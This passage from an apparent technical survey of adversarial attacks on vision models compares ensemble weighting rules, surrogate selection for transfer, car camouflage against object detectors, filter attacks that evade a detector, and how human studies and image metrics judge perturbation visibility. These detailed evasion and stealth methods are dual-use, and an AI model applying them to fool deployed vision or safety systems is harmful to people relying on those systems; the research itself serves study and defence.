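Setting the derivative to zero gives 2w = 32(1 − w), so w = 16/17. The model with the weaker gradient gets 16/17 of the weight, and the other gets 1/17. Whenever the gradients are perpendicular, each model's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the squared length of its gradient.

| Rule | Weights | Rise in loss 1 per unit step | Rise in loss 2 per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
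| Equal weights | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.24 | 3.88 |
| Multiple gradient descent | 16/17, 1/17 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The algorithm makes both models' losses rise at the same rate, so it has to devote most of the step to the model whose loss responds least.

The imbalance gets worse if the gradients partly agree. When their cosine similarity is higher than the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one, here 1/4, the shortest combination is the shorter gradient alone, and the model with the longer gradient gets no weight.

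This is close to what happened in Bui and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient lengths were 7.15 for ResNet18, 4.29 for VGG16, 7.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.98 for EfficientNet. EfficientNet's gradients had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.41 with the others and were only 0.13 to 0.23 times as long. Because the similarities exceed the length ratios, the exact solution for these averages gives EfficientNet all the weight. In practice it got 0.53 on average and the others got between 0.15 and 0.17, partly because the attack adjusts the weights only approximately, in ten small steps at a time.

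EfficientNet's gradient is weak whether or not the current image already fools it, so a weak gradient does not show that the model has yet to be fooled. As a result, the attack keeps changing the image to fool EfficientNet after it has already succeeded.

The algorithm is also guaranteed only to stop at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small permitted step raises all the losses at once. If the losses were concave in δ, no other perturbation within the budget could raise them all either. But neural network losses are not concave, so a perturbation elsewhere within the budget may have higher losses on every model. Bui and colleagues call the end point Pareto optimal, but their condition establishes only that it is Pareto stationary.

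Real attacks also take larger steps, and under an l∞ budget they use only the sign of the combined gradient. Suppose the combined gradient is (1, 0.1) and one model's gradient is (2, −3). A small step along (1, 0.1) raises that model's loss, at a rate of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The sign step is along (1, 1) and lowers the loss, at a rate of 2 − 3 = −1.

In one published run, EfficientNet's loss kept rising after about ten steps while the other three models' losses fell. Bui and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack had reached the Pareto front, because none of the later perturbations dominated another. This is weak evidence, since a perturbation the attack never tried could dominate all of them.

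### TA-MOO: more weight for models not yet fooled

TA-MOO, the method Bui and colleagues propose, uses a piece of information that the other three rules ignore, namely which models the current image already fools. It chooses the weights by minimising the squared length of the combined gradient plus λ times a penalty. If the image fools the first s of the m models and at least one remains, the penalty is

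Ω(w) = Σᵢ₌₁…ₛ wᵢ² + (1 − Σᵢ₌ₛ₊₁…ₘ wᵢ)² / (m − s)

This is the squared distance from w to the nearest set of weights that assigns zero weight to the fooled models. The sum on the left grows with any weight on a fooled model, and the term on the right grows as the total weight on the unfooled models falls below 1. With λ = 0, the method is plain multiple gradient descent. As λ grows, it approaches multiple gradient descent on the unfooled models alone.

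In the example with gradient lengths 1 and 4, suppose the image fools only the model with the weaker gradient. If that model has weight w, both terms of the penalty equal w², and the attack minimises

w² + 16(1 − w)² + 2λw²

The solution is w = 16 / (17 + 2λ). The weight drops from 0.94 at λ = 0 to 0.07 at λ = 100, the value Bui and colleagues used. The fooled model keeps a little influence, which helps to stop the attack from undoing its success on that model.

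The main test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The four victim models were also the surrogates, so this was a white-box attack on several models at once.

| Rule | All four fooled | Average per model | GoogLeNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21% | 48.34% | 48.38% | 47.03% |
| Min-max | 35.75% | 51.56% | not reported | not reported |
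| Multiple gradient descent | 25.16% | 44.76% | 37.05% | 56.11% |
| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 51.10% | 49.29% | 53.40% |

Plain multiple gradient descent did worse than equal weights. Its success on EfficientNet was close to the roughly 59% that an attack on EfficientNet alone achieves, but this reduced its success on the other models. To check the explanation, Bui and colleagues replaced the ensemble with four ResNet18s, whose gradient lengths were similar (5.67 to 8.41). Multiple gradient descent then beat equal weights, 32.50% to 28.17%, and TA-MOO reached 41.01%.

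They also tried three methods from multi-task learning, two of which, PCGrad and CAGrad, are designed for gradients that point in opposite directions. CAGrad did best, fooling all four original models on 30.23% of images. The small gain makes sense because these gradients mostly agree in direction and differ in length.

TA-MOO's lead over min-max is narrower and less certain. It was 2.3 percentage points with cross-entropy, 3.1 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 0.6 with a third loss. Bui and colleagues chose λ after trying values from 1 to 1,000 on this CIFAR-10 ensemble and on the transformation task described below. With λ = 1, TA-MOO fooled all four models on only 29.14% of images. Bui and colleagues kept min-max at γ = 3 in every experiment, so tuning γ might reduce TA-MOO's lead. TA-MOO also took three times as long per image as equal weights and about a quarter longer than min-max, though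 nobody had optimised the code for speed.

On ImageNet, TA-MOO improved more on equal weights when one model in the ensemble was much easier to fool than the others. In untargeted attacks on three adversarially trained models, equal weights fooled all three on 48.58% of images and TA-MOO on 49.80%. When an ordinary ResNet-50 replaced one of them, the figures were 34.24% and 49.46%. Every weighting rule fooled the ordinary model almost always, so equal weights probably wasted much of each step on raising its loss further.

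### The same rules for many images or many views

The goals do not have to be different models. A universal perturbation has to work on many images, so each image can be a goal. Bui and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 test set into groups and gave each group one shared perturbation. It almost never fooled the classifier on every image in a group, so they report the average success rate. These are the results for ResNet18:

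| Rule | 4 images per group | 8 images | 12 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 37.52% | 30.34% | 27.41% | 24.31% |
| Min-max | 50.13% | 33.68% | 20.46% | 14.73% |
| Multiple gradient descent | 43.80% | 35.92% | 31.41% | 26.83% |
| TA-MOO | 48.00% | 39.31% | 34.96% | 30.12% |

Min-max is the best method for small groups of images and the worst for large ones. This is probably because a large group nearly always contains an image on which no shared perturbation can fool the model, and min-max keeps optimising for that image.

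Multiple gradient descent works better on groups of images than it did on the four models, because it gives more weight to weaker gradients, and here those come from the images that do not yet fool the classifier. In one group of eight images, the three that already fooled the classifier had gradient lengths of about 10 and weights below 0.03. The other five had much weaker gradients and weights of about 0.18. TA-MOO is not always best, however. With EfficientNet as the victim and groups of eight or more CIFAR-10 images, equal weights did better. With 20 images, for example, they reached 33.49%, compared with 30.41% for TA-MOO.

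An attacker may also want one altered image to keep working after someone flips, crops, rotates or brightens it. In this test, fooling the model on each of seven versions of the image, including the unchanged one, was a separate goal. On CIFAR-10, TA-MOO fooled ResNet18 on all seven versions for 31.10% of images, min-max for 30.54%, equal weights for 25.98% and multiple gradient descent for 21.25%. Multiple gradient descent again concentrated on one goal, succeeding on 87% of upside-down images but only 34% of images flipped left to right.

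When the strength of each change was random, TA-MOO fell to 28.26%, below equal weights at 31.47%. One of the brightness adjustments sometimes produced infinite gradients, which disrupted any rule based on gradient lengths. Replacing each infinite gradient with the last valid one raised TA-MOO to 32.96%, slightly below min-max at 33.35%.

### Do better weights help on unseen models?

Bui and colleagues also tested transfer by crafting adversarial examples on ResNet18, MobileNet and EfficientNet and counting how often these examples fooled every model in a target ensemble.

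| Target ensemble | Members used as surrogates | Equal weights | Min-max | TA-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, VGG16, WideResNet | 1 of 3 | 25.03% | 23.75% | 25.13% |
| EfficientNet, VGG16, WideResNet | 1 of 3 | 22.13% | 22.39% | 23.59% |
| MobileNet, VGG16, WideResNet | 1 of 3 | 22.73% | 23.34% | 24.38% |
| ResNet18, EfficientNet, VGG16 | 2 of 3 | 29.50% | 32.57% | 33.00% |
| MobileNet, EfficientNet, VGG16 | 2 of 3 | 28.44% | 32.75% | 33.05% |
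| ResNet18, MobileNet, EfficientNet, VGG16 | 3 of 4 | 26.95% | 31.85% | 32.14% |
| All five models | 3 of 5 | 20.50% | 21.99% | 23.04% |

TA-MOO has the highest figure in every row, but none of these tests measures transfer to unseen models alone, because every target contains at least one surrogate. An example counts as a success only if it fools that surrogate too, so part of the gain may come from the surrogate rather than the unseen models. The gains over equal weights are largest, at 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points, where only one member of the target is unseen. Where only one member is a surrogate, they are 0.1 (ten images out of 10,000), 1.5 and 1.7 points.

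The 2026 benchmark does, for other ways of combining surrogates. On the nine models that were not surrogates, averaging the published figures gives the following:

| Way of combining surrogates | Average on nine unseen models |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.2% |
| AdaEA (adapts the weights and reduces differences between gradients) | 52.6% |
| SMER (attacks surrogates in random batches and learns the weights) | 51.7% |
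| SVRE (corrects for variation between the models' gradients) | 51.4% |
| CWA (seeks flat regions and nearby peaks) | 43.2% |
| MBA (samples many versions of a surrogate) | 63.0% |

Compared with plain averaging, AdaEA gains 0.4 points and SMER loses 0.5, which hardly supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that methods with adaptive weights perform better. The clear winner, MBA, fine-tunes a surrogate once and then samples many slightly different models from the result. Having many varied surrogates therefore seems to matter more for transfer than how they are weighted.

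### Choosing the surrogates

The best choice of surrogate depends on whether the victim model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks against 78 CIFAR-10 models and 85 ImageNet models, using both undefended surrogates and defended ones, most of them adversarially trained. The table shows the average share of images mislabelled on each dataset, and the defended surrogate it uses is moderately robust.

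| Victims | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

An attack works best when the surrogate and victim are both defended or both undefended. Transfer benchmarks usually rely on undefended surrogates, so they make defended models look safer than they are. For the VNI-FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, switching to a defended surrogate raised the added error on defended victims from 3.4 to 17.2 percentage points. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness had little consistent effect.

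An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has a defence therefore faces a trade-off between fooling defended models and fooling undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, none of the 36 combinations of attack and surrogate achieved both an error rate above 20% on defended models and one above 60% on undefended models. The best compromise may be LGV, which keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting models. Starting from the defended surrogate of middling robustness, it reached error rates of 91.9% on undefended victims and 18.7% on defended ones.

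An obvious alternative is to use both adversarially trained and ordinary models as surrogates. The ImageNet ensemble of two adversarially trained models and one ordinary ResNet-50 did this, and the weighting rule mattered a great deal. But that test covered only the surrogates, so it is still unknown whether perturbations made with such a mixture transfer well to both kinds of unseen model.

Another approach is to choose surrogates with dissimilar gradients. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* for camouflage that hides a car from object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image. The attack optimises a texture for the car's surface, and the change is not meant to be small. They start with the two detectors whose gradients are least similar. They then compare each remaining detector with those already chosen, note its highest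 gradient similarity to any of them, and add the detector for which this value is lowest. They repeat this step to add more detectors.

In their tests, perturbations optimised on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than those optimised on more varied pairs. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew from two to four detectors, but a fifth added little because its gradients overlapped with those of the others. With a single surrogate, having gradients similar to those of the victim models helped. A texture optimised on the transformer-based Swin-T worked better on unseen convolutional networks than one optimised on YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 is also convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the unseen networks.

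Liu and colleagues warn that very different gradients can cancel each other out. Their selection procedure sets no lower limit on similarity and relies on the rule that combines the gradients, orthogonal gradient alignment, to deal with this. The rule divides the texture into small patches. Within each patch, it makes the detectors' gradients perpendicular and equally long, then gives more weight to the detectors that are harder to fool. The gradients of length 1 and 4 are already perpendicular, so it would only equalise their lengths. If they were then weighted equally, a unit step would raise the losses by 0.71 and 2.83. Each increase is between those produced by plain equal weights and by multiple gradient descent.

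The full attack succeeded on 76.8% of samples against the four surrogate detectors, 82.1% against unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% against unseen transformers. An attack counted as successful if it pushed the detector's confidence in the car below 50%, so these figures are not comparable with the error rates above. The rates were about ten percentage points lower on photographs of a physical 1:18 scale model. Treating the whole texture as one patch reduced success on unseen convolutional detectors to 71.0%, which suggests that the detectors' gradients conflict in some parts of the car and agree in others.

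The clearest comparison with equal weights comes from textures meant to fool both a detector and a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The scores measure how well each model still finds the car, so lower scores are better for the attacker.

| Surrogates and rule | Swin-T (detector) | Dino-C (detector, unseen) | KNet (segmentation) | SAN (segmentation, unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
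| No camouflage | 93.8 | 80.7 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Swin-T and KNet, equal weights | 57.1 | 37.4 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Swin-T and KNet, gradient alignment | 46.6 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Swin-T and YOLOv3, gradient alignment | 41.5 | 16.6 | 71.4 | 80.4 |

With the same surrogates, gradient alignment dominates equal weights, and it also improves the attack on the unseen models. Replacing the segmentation network with a second detector strengthens the attack on detectors but weakens it on segmentation, so neither of the last two rows dominates the other.

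For the camouflage task, Liu and colleagues also adapted SMER and NAMEA, a 2026 attack that uses the models' attention maps to separate their gradients. Both did worse than gradient alignment, but they were designed to perturb pixels directly, so the result is weak evidence of how they would compare on ordinary image classification. A test of gradient alignment on image classifiers is also missing. Alignment might help less there, since the gradients of the classifiers Bui and colleagues measured differed in length but rarely conflicted.

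## How is it measured whether people can see a perturbation?

Most of the attacks so far limit the norm of the perturbation without checking whether people would notice it. Asking people is the most reliable check, but it is too slow for a search that tests thousands of candidates per image. Attackers therefore use image-quality metrics, which are formulas or neural networks that estimate how good an image looks or how similar two images are.

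### Equal norms, unequal visibility

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that people notice changes more on flat areas than on textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. For example, suppose the perturbation (0.03, 0.03, −0.03, −0.03) is added to a flat patch of four pixels, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and to a textured one, (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7). Every norm of the change is the same in both cases, but the perturbation is easier to see on the flat patch, where it creates an edge of height 0.06. The textured patch already has steps of 0.4, nearly seven times as high, so the new pattern is easy to miss.

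Differences between attacks can be just as large. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an l∞ budget of 16/255. It told them that half the images were clean and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack (AnyAttack), 54% from another (SSA-CWA) and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because picking 20 of 40 images fixes the average at 50%.

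### What the metrics compute

Full-reference metrics compare the altered image with the clean one. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which is 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared change) when pixel values run from 0 to 1. PSNR is the l2 norm on another scale, so it has the same weakness, and both patches above score 30.5 decibels. An l∞ budget of 16/255 guarantees at least 24 decibels, wherever the changes fall.

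The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the brightness and the pattern of two images within small windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁) × (2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

Here μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. With these constants, the flat patch scores 0.50 and the textured patch 0.99, so SSIM captures the difference that PSNR misses. Brightening the whole flat patch by 0.03, a change with the same norms, scores 0.998. The original formula works on greyscale images, so a version that first converts colour images to grey can miss a change of hue.

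The other common metrics rely on learned features or image statistics. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes LPIPS and DISTS, and *One-for-Many* (Baia) describes NIQE.

| Metric | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (full-reference) | Distance between the features that a recognition network extracts from the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements | Changes that the network's features do not register |
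| DISTS (full-reference) | SSIM-like comparison of such features, using averages over the whole image | Replaced texture, such as one patch of grass for another, which it tolerates by design |
| NIQE (no-reference) | Distance between the image's statistics and those of unaltered photographs | Changed content that still has natural statistics |
| CLIP-IQA (no-reference) | Whether an image-and-text model matches the image better to "good photo" or "bad photo" | Changed content in a good-looking photo |
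| FID (distributional) | Distance between the means and covariances of network features for two sets of images | Small local flaws, and the quality of any single image |

FID also depends on the number of images in each set, and Dai and colleagues warn that it is unreliable on small sets of adversarial examples. They report nine metrics from all three groups because the metrics can give conflicting results for the same image.

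### Putting a perceptual measure into the attack

An attacker can replace the norm in the earlier formulas with one of these measures. In 2020, Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced it with CIEDE2000, a formula designed to match how different two colours look to people. Minimising CIEDE2000 allows large changes in pixel values where the eye is less sensitive to colour. Other attacks limit LPIPS instead of a norm.

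A just-noticeable-difference map sets a separate limit for each pixel by estimating, from local brightness and contrast, the smallest change the eye can perceive there. Pixels surrounded by stronger edges have higher limits. The attacker multiplies the perturbation by this map, so a pixel in a clear sky might change by at most 0.01 and one in foliage by 0.05. PS Attack, one of the transfer attacks that Dai and colleagues test, uses a precomputed map of this kind.

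In a diffusion-based attack, the attacker converts the clean image to a compressed version, called a latent, changes the latent and decodes it back into an image. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and latent diffusion models do this on the latent. A small change to the latent can alter a shape or a texture, whereas a small change to pixels typically looks like noise.

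Three such attacks recur in the human tests below, and each balances success against appearance in a way described in earlier sections. DiffAttack minimises a weighted sum of the attack loss and terms based on the diffusion model's attention maps, which help to preserve the image's structure. ACA limits the size of the change in the latent space. AdvPP draws images from a probability distribution that is the product of two others, one favouring images that fool the classifier and the other favouring images close to the original. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so AdvPP, like DiffAttack, uses a scalarisation. These attacks are slow. DiffAttack takes about ten times as long as the attack it builds on, according to Dai and colleagues, and ACA needs about 2.5 minutes per image.

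### Attacks with photo filters

Unrestricted attacks do not limit the norm of the pixel changes. An Instagram-style photo filter may change every pixel a great deal, but people are used to seeing filtered photographs. In *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Baia, Milani and Poggioni (2021) searched for a single sequence of filters that fools a classifier on almost any image. They aimed for a high attack success rate, a low detection rate (the share of altered images that an automatic detector flags) and little visible change.

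The search has two levels and needs no gradients from the classifier.

1. An outer genetic algorithm keeps a population of filter sequences. It makes new ones by joining parts of two sequences and by swapping single filters.
2. For each sequence, an inner search tunes two numbers per filter: the intensity of the effect and how far to blend the filtered image with the original. It tries random variations, estimates which direction improves the goals and moves that way.
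3. The attack applies the tuned sequence to 200 CIFAR-10 images and scores all three goals.
4. The best sequences survive to the next round. Six rounds were usually enough.

To measure visible change, Baia and colleagues first tried NIQE and two other no-reference metrics, but the scores had no clear relation to how strongly the filters had altered an image. They then trained a neural network to reproduce clean images and used its error on a filtered image as the third objective, since the network should reproduce unfamiliar-looking images badly.

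The detector was feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by reducing its colour depth, and flags the image as adversarial if this changes the classifier's output a lot. It had caught 84.5% of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Filters in the sequence | Success on the 200 search images | Success on 9,800 other images | Detection on the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.0% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
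| 6 | 80.5% | 78.6% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 82.5% | 79.5% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 83.5% | 79.2% | 1.2% |

Attack success drops by only two to four percentage points on new images, so the sequences are not specific to the 200 images used in the search. The search optimised against the same detector that was used to measure the low detection rates, so a different detector might catch far more. The results also give only one sequence per length, rather than the range of trade-offs that a Pareto search can supply.

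Longer sequences sometimes gave images a dull, "sandblasted" look that the reproduction error did not capture. No human participants judged the images, which were only 32 × 32 pixels.

### SCOOTER: 346 people judge unrestricted attacks

Many papers on unrestricted attacks describe their images as imperceptible based on metrics or small surveys. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims with 346 people recruited online, and between 50 and 74 of them judged each of six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours selected regions, and NCF gives each region colours taken from a library of real scenes. The other three were DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA.

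All six attacked the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist l∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Fazlija and colleagues had checked the photographs by hand for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. Participants saw only images that fooled the classifier.

Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images appeared one at a time in random order, so participants could not compare an altered image side by side with its original. Six more images served as attention checks, and anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

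SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to check whether real and altered images receive similar ratings. The test starts from the assumption that the mean ratings differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out. With an ordinary test for a difference, finding none could mean that the images are indistinguishable or that the study is too small. In the equivalence test, if the observed gap is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.05, the plausible range extends to about 0.18 and the attack passes. If the gap is the same but the standard error is 0.1, the range extends to about 0.26 and the attack fails. Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin of 0.2 because the mean rating of real images varied by about that much between random groups of 50 participants.

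| Attack | Success on the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every attack failed, and even the smallest gap is more than five times the permitted one. SCOOTER reports mean ratings rather than the share of edits that people spotted, but a mean near −1.7 implies that most participants were sure the images had been edited. A seventh study found a gap of 1.01 for GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack that fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of images.

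The more successful attacks tended to be easier to see. ACA dominates SemanticAdv and cAdv, since it succeeds more often with a smaller gap. Among the remaining four attacks, including ACA, each gain in success comes with a larger gap. However, six attacks, each run at only one setting, are too few to establish a rule.

AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs and rate them lower. Participants in those two studies took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19.

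These results probably overstate how visible the attacks are in ordinary use. The participants were looking for edits, and an attack has to make larger changes to fool a hardened classifier than an ordinary one. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the hardened classifier is one reason the colour attacks looked worse than in the papers that introduced them.

### How well metrics agreed with the ratings

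Fazlija and colleagues compared the average rating of each altered image with 15 full-reference metrics. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the metric ranks the images exactly as people do and 0 means no relation. TOPIQ is a recent neural-network metric that uses an image's content to determine which distortions matter most. The last column is for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that received instructions similar to the participants'.

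| Attack | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 metrics | Altered images that GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.46 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −0.06 | 0.17 (PieAPP) | 90.2% |
| NCF | 0.13 | 0.15 (PSNR) | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) | 29.5% |
| ACA | 0.14 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) | 61.4% |

Some of this weak agreement comes from noise in the ratings. The 61 people who judged NCF gave 3,050 ratings spread over 1,839 altered images, or fewer than two per image, and no metric can predict such an average well. AdvPP is stronger evidence against the metrics. Its images had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation was still only 0.10. (The ratings were also almost unrelated to how many other classifiers an image fooled.)

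GPT-4o classified 95.8% of the real photographs as real, but it did worst on AdvPP, the least visible of the six attacks. It can therefore screen out obvious failures but can't confirm that an attack is hard to see. Newer models may do better.

The distributional metrics ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order to people. A combined score based mostly on such metrics ranked NCF first, although people found it the easiest to spot. NCF's Fréchet distance, a version of FID that uses features from a different network, was 147, against 1,865 for AdvPP. Part of the reason may be that NCF succeeded on about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs and AdvPP on about 240, so the NCF set covers nearly the same scenes as the real set, unlike the AdvPP set. This difference in coverage would make the two distances differ even if neither attack left any visible trace.

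### Human tests of norm-limited attacks

The largest of these tests is in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). Each of 330 people saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and four altered at l∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two smallest budgets. They identified most altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, which is half the usual budget in transfer research.

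Other studies found quite different rates at the same budgets. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which alters portraits to stop image generators from learning a face, people answered correctly 88.3% of the time at 16/255 and 35% at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* ran a separate test with 25 clean and 25 altered images, in which participants identified 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

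The attacks, images and tasks differ. Faces contain a lot of smooth skin, and the bird survey mixed clean and altered versions of the same photograph, which lets people compare them. Perturbations with a budget of 8/255 therefore vary in visibility, and a detection rate means little without a description of the test.

Attacks designed with perceptibility in mind can be much harder to notice than their rivals. *IAP* (2025) places a patch where it will be least noticeable and limits how visible its pixels are. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, saw clean and altered images side by side. They correctly identified the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tested participants in one room on one monitor, which avoids the differences between screens that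 affect online surveys. They found its lighting-based changes less noticeable than those of two rival attacks.

### Can a metric be the goal?

A metric that works well for comparing finished images may fail when an optimiser minimises it. Suppose a metric uses only the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels. It then gives no difference between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so an attacker who minimises it can add strong stripes without changing its value.

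Ding and colleagues showed that real metrics have this problem. They started from pure noise or a heavily compressed picture and adjusted the pixels to match a clean original as closely as possible according to each of 17 full-reference metrics. The score improved substantially every time, but many of the final images looked worse than the starting point. The metrics that failed discard information, so visibly different images can get the same score. Optimising for MS-SSIM (SSIM computed at several image sizes) or DISTS recovered the original, because only the original has a distance of zero under these metrics. But DISTS tolerates replaced texture, which an attacker could exploit.

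Another metric in the study, GMSD, measures how much the distortion varies across an image, so even a strong distortion gets a perfect score if it is the same everywhere.

A metric that agrees more closely with human judgements is not necessarily a better objective for optimisation. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to enlarge small images, using each of six versions of a DISTS-like metric as the objective. The version with random weights agreed least with human judgements on standard tests, yet it produced images with a higher average quality score (58.0) than two of the trained versions did (54.4 and 42.0). Adding a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones brought the scores for all five trained versions to about 62. These scores came from other automatic metrics,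 so human judges might rank the results differently.

Several studies attack the metrics directly. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), nearly invisible changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value pushed LPIPS above 0.5, a large distance, on almost every test image. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used imperceptible changes to reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third, and *LipSim* (2023) did the same to the newer metric DreamSim. In these attacks, an image that looks unchanged scores badly. An attacker who minimises the metric needs the opposite error, a visible change that scores well. The "sandblasted" filter images and the failures that Ding and colleagues found are examples of this opposite error.

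Restricting the search makes it harder for an attack to exploit a metric's errors. Ding and colleagues began far from the clean image, whereas an attack with a small norm budget stays close to it. Unrestricted attacks have no such budget, but they can limit their search to images that are plausible under a generative model. *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* (2024) found that even no-reference metrics can guide image enhancement if the optimiser adjusts a diffusion model's latent rather than the pixels. However, that optimiser did not also have to fool a classifier. SCOOTER's results for DiffAttack and ACA show that working in the latent space does not by itself hide the changes.

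It also helps to judge the result with metrics that the attack did not optimise. None of the nine metrics that Dai and colleagues use is part of their attack's objective, but metrics built on similar networks may share errors. A SCOOTER study with 50 participants costs about £215, which is too much to repeat inside a search but affordable as a test of the finished attack.

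## Does an attack that transfers better have to be easier to see?

Two studies reach opposite conclusions from largely consistent measurements. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that nearly every attack designed to transfer was more visible than plain PGD at the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. They concluded that stealth and transferability may conflict. Dai and colleagues later replied that attacks shouldn't be compared at the same budget, because a stronger attack can reach the same success rate with a smaller one. They found that, at equal success rates, the stronger attack's images usually score better than PGD's on imperceptibility.

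### Twenty-three attacks at one budget

Zhao and colleagues used 23 attacks to alter 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and tested the results on other models, including three undefended convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Some of the attacks add momentum or transform the input. Others disrupt the surrogate's internal features, modify the surrogate, or train a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for any image in one pass.

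Five metrics measured visibility: PSNR, SSIM, the CIEDE2000 colour difference, LPIPS and FID. Comparing each of the 23 attacks with PGD on each metric gives 115 comparisons, and PGD scored better in 114. The exception was the SSIM of RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate and produces smooth perturbations.

The table shows five of the attacks at 16/255. The success rate is an average over the four undefended models, none of which is the surrogate. Higher values are better for PSNR, and lower values are better for LPIPS and FID.

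| Attack | Success on unseen models | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI (momentum) | 62.8% | 24.9 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI (resizing and padding) | 76.2% | 28.0 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| FIA (disrupts important features) | 86.2% | 26.5 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| GAPF (generator) | 92.7% | 25.4 | 0.250 | 215.2 |

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples which image looked better in each of 3,000 pairs of altered images. The students judged images from the generator attacks, which transferred best, to look the worst. These attacks were also the easiest for a machine to recognise. A network trained to tell which of the 24 attacks (including PGD) had altered an image was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing, and it identified the generator attacks perfectly.

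Even at this single budget, however, the increase in visibility that comes with better transfer varies between attacks. DI succeeds far more often than PGD with almost the same PSNR and LPIPS, and only its FID is clearly worse. MI transfers less well than DI and has much worse PSNR and LPIPS. An attack can also be more visible without transferring better. AA, which pushes the surrogate's features towards those of another image, averaged 48.9%, below PGD, and scored worse on all five metrics.

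### The same attacks at equal success

PGD's images look cleaner at a budget of 16/255, but they fool fewer models, with an average success rate of only 32% in Dai and colleagues' tests. When they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, stronger attacks reached 32% at much smaller budgets and had better scores there than PGD had at 16/255.

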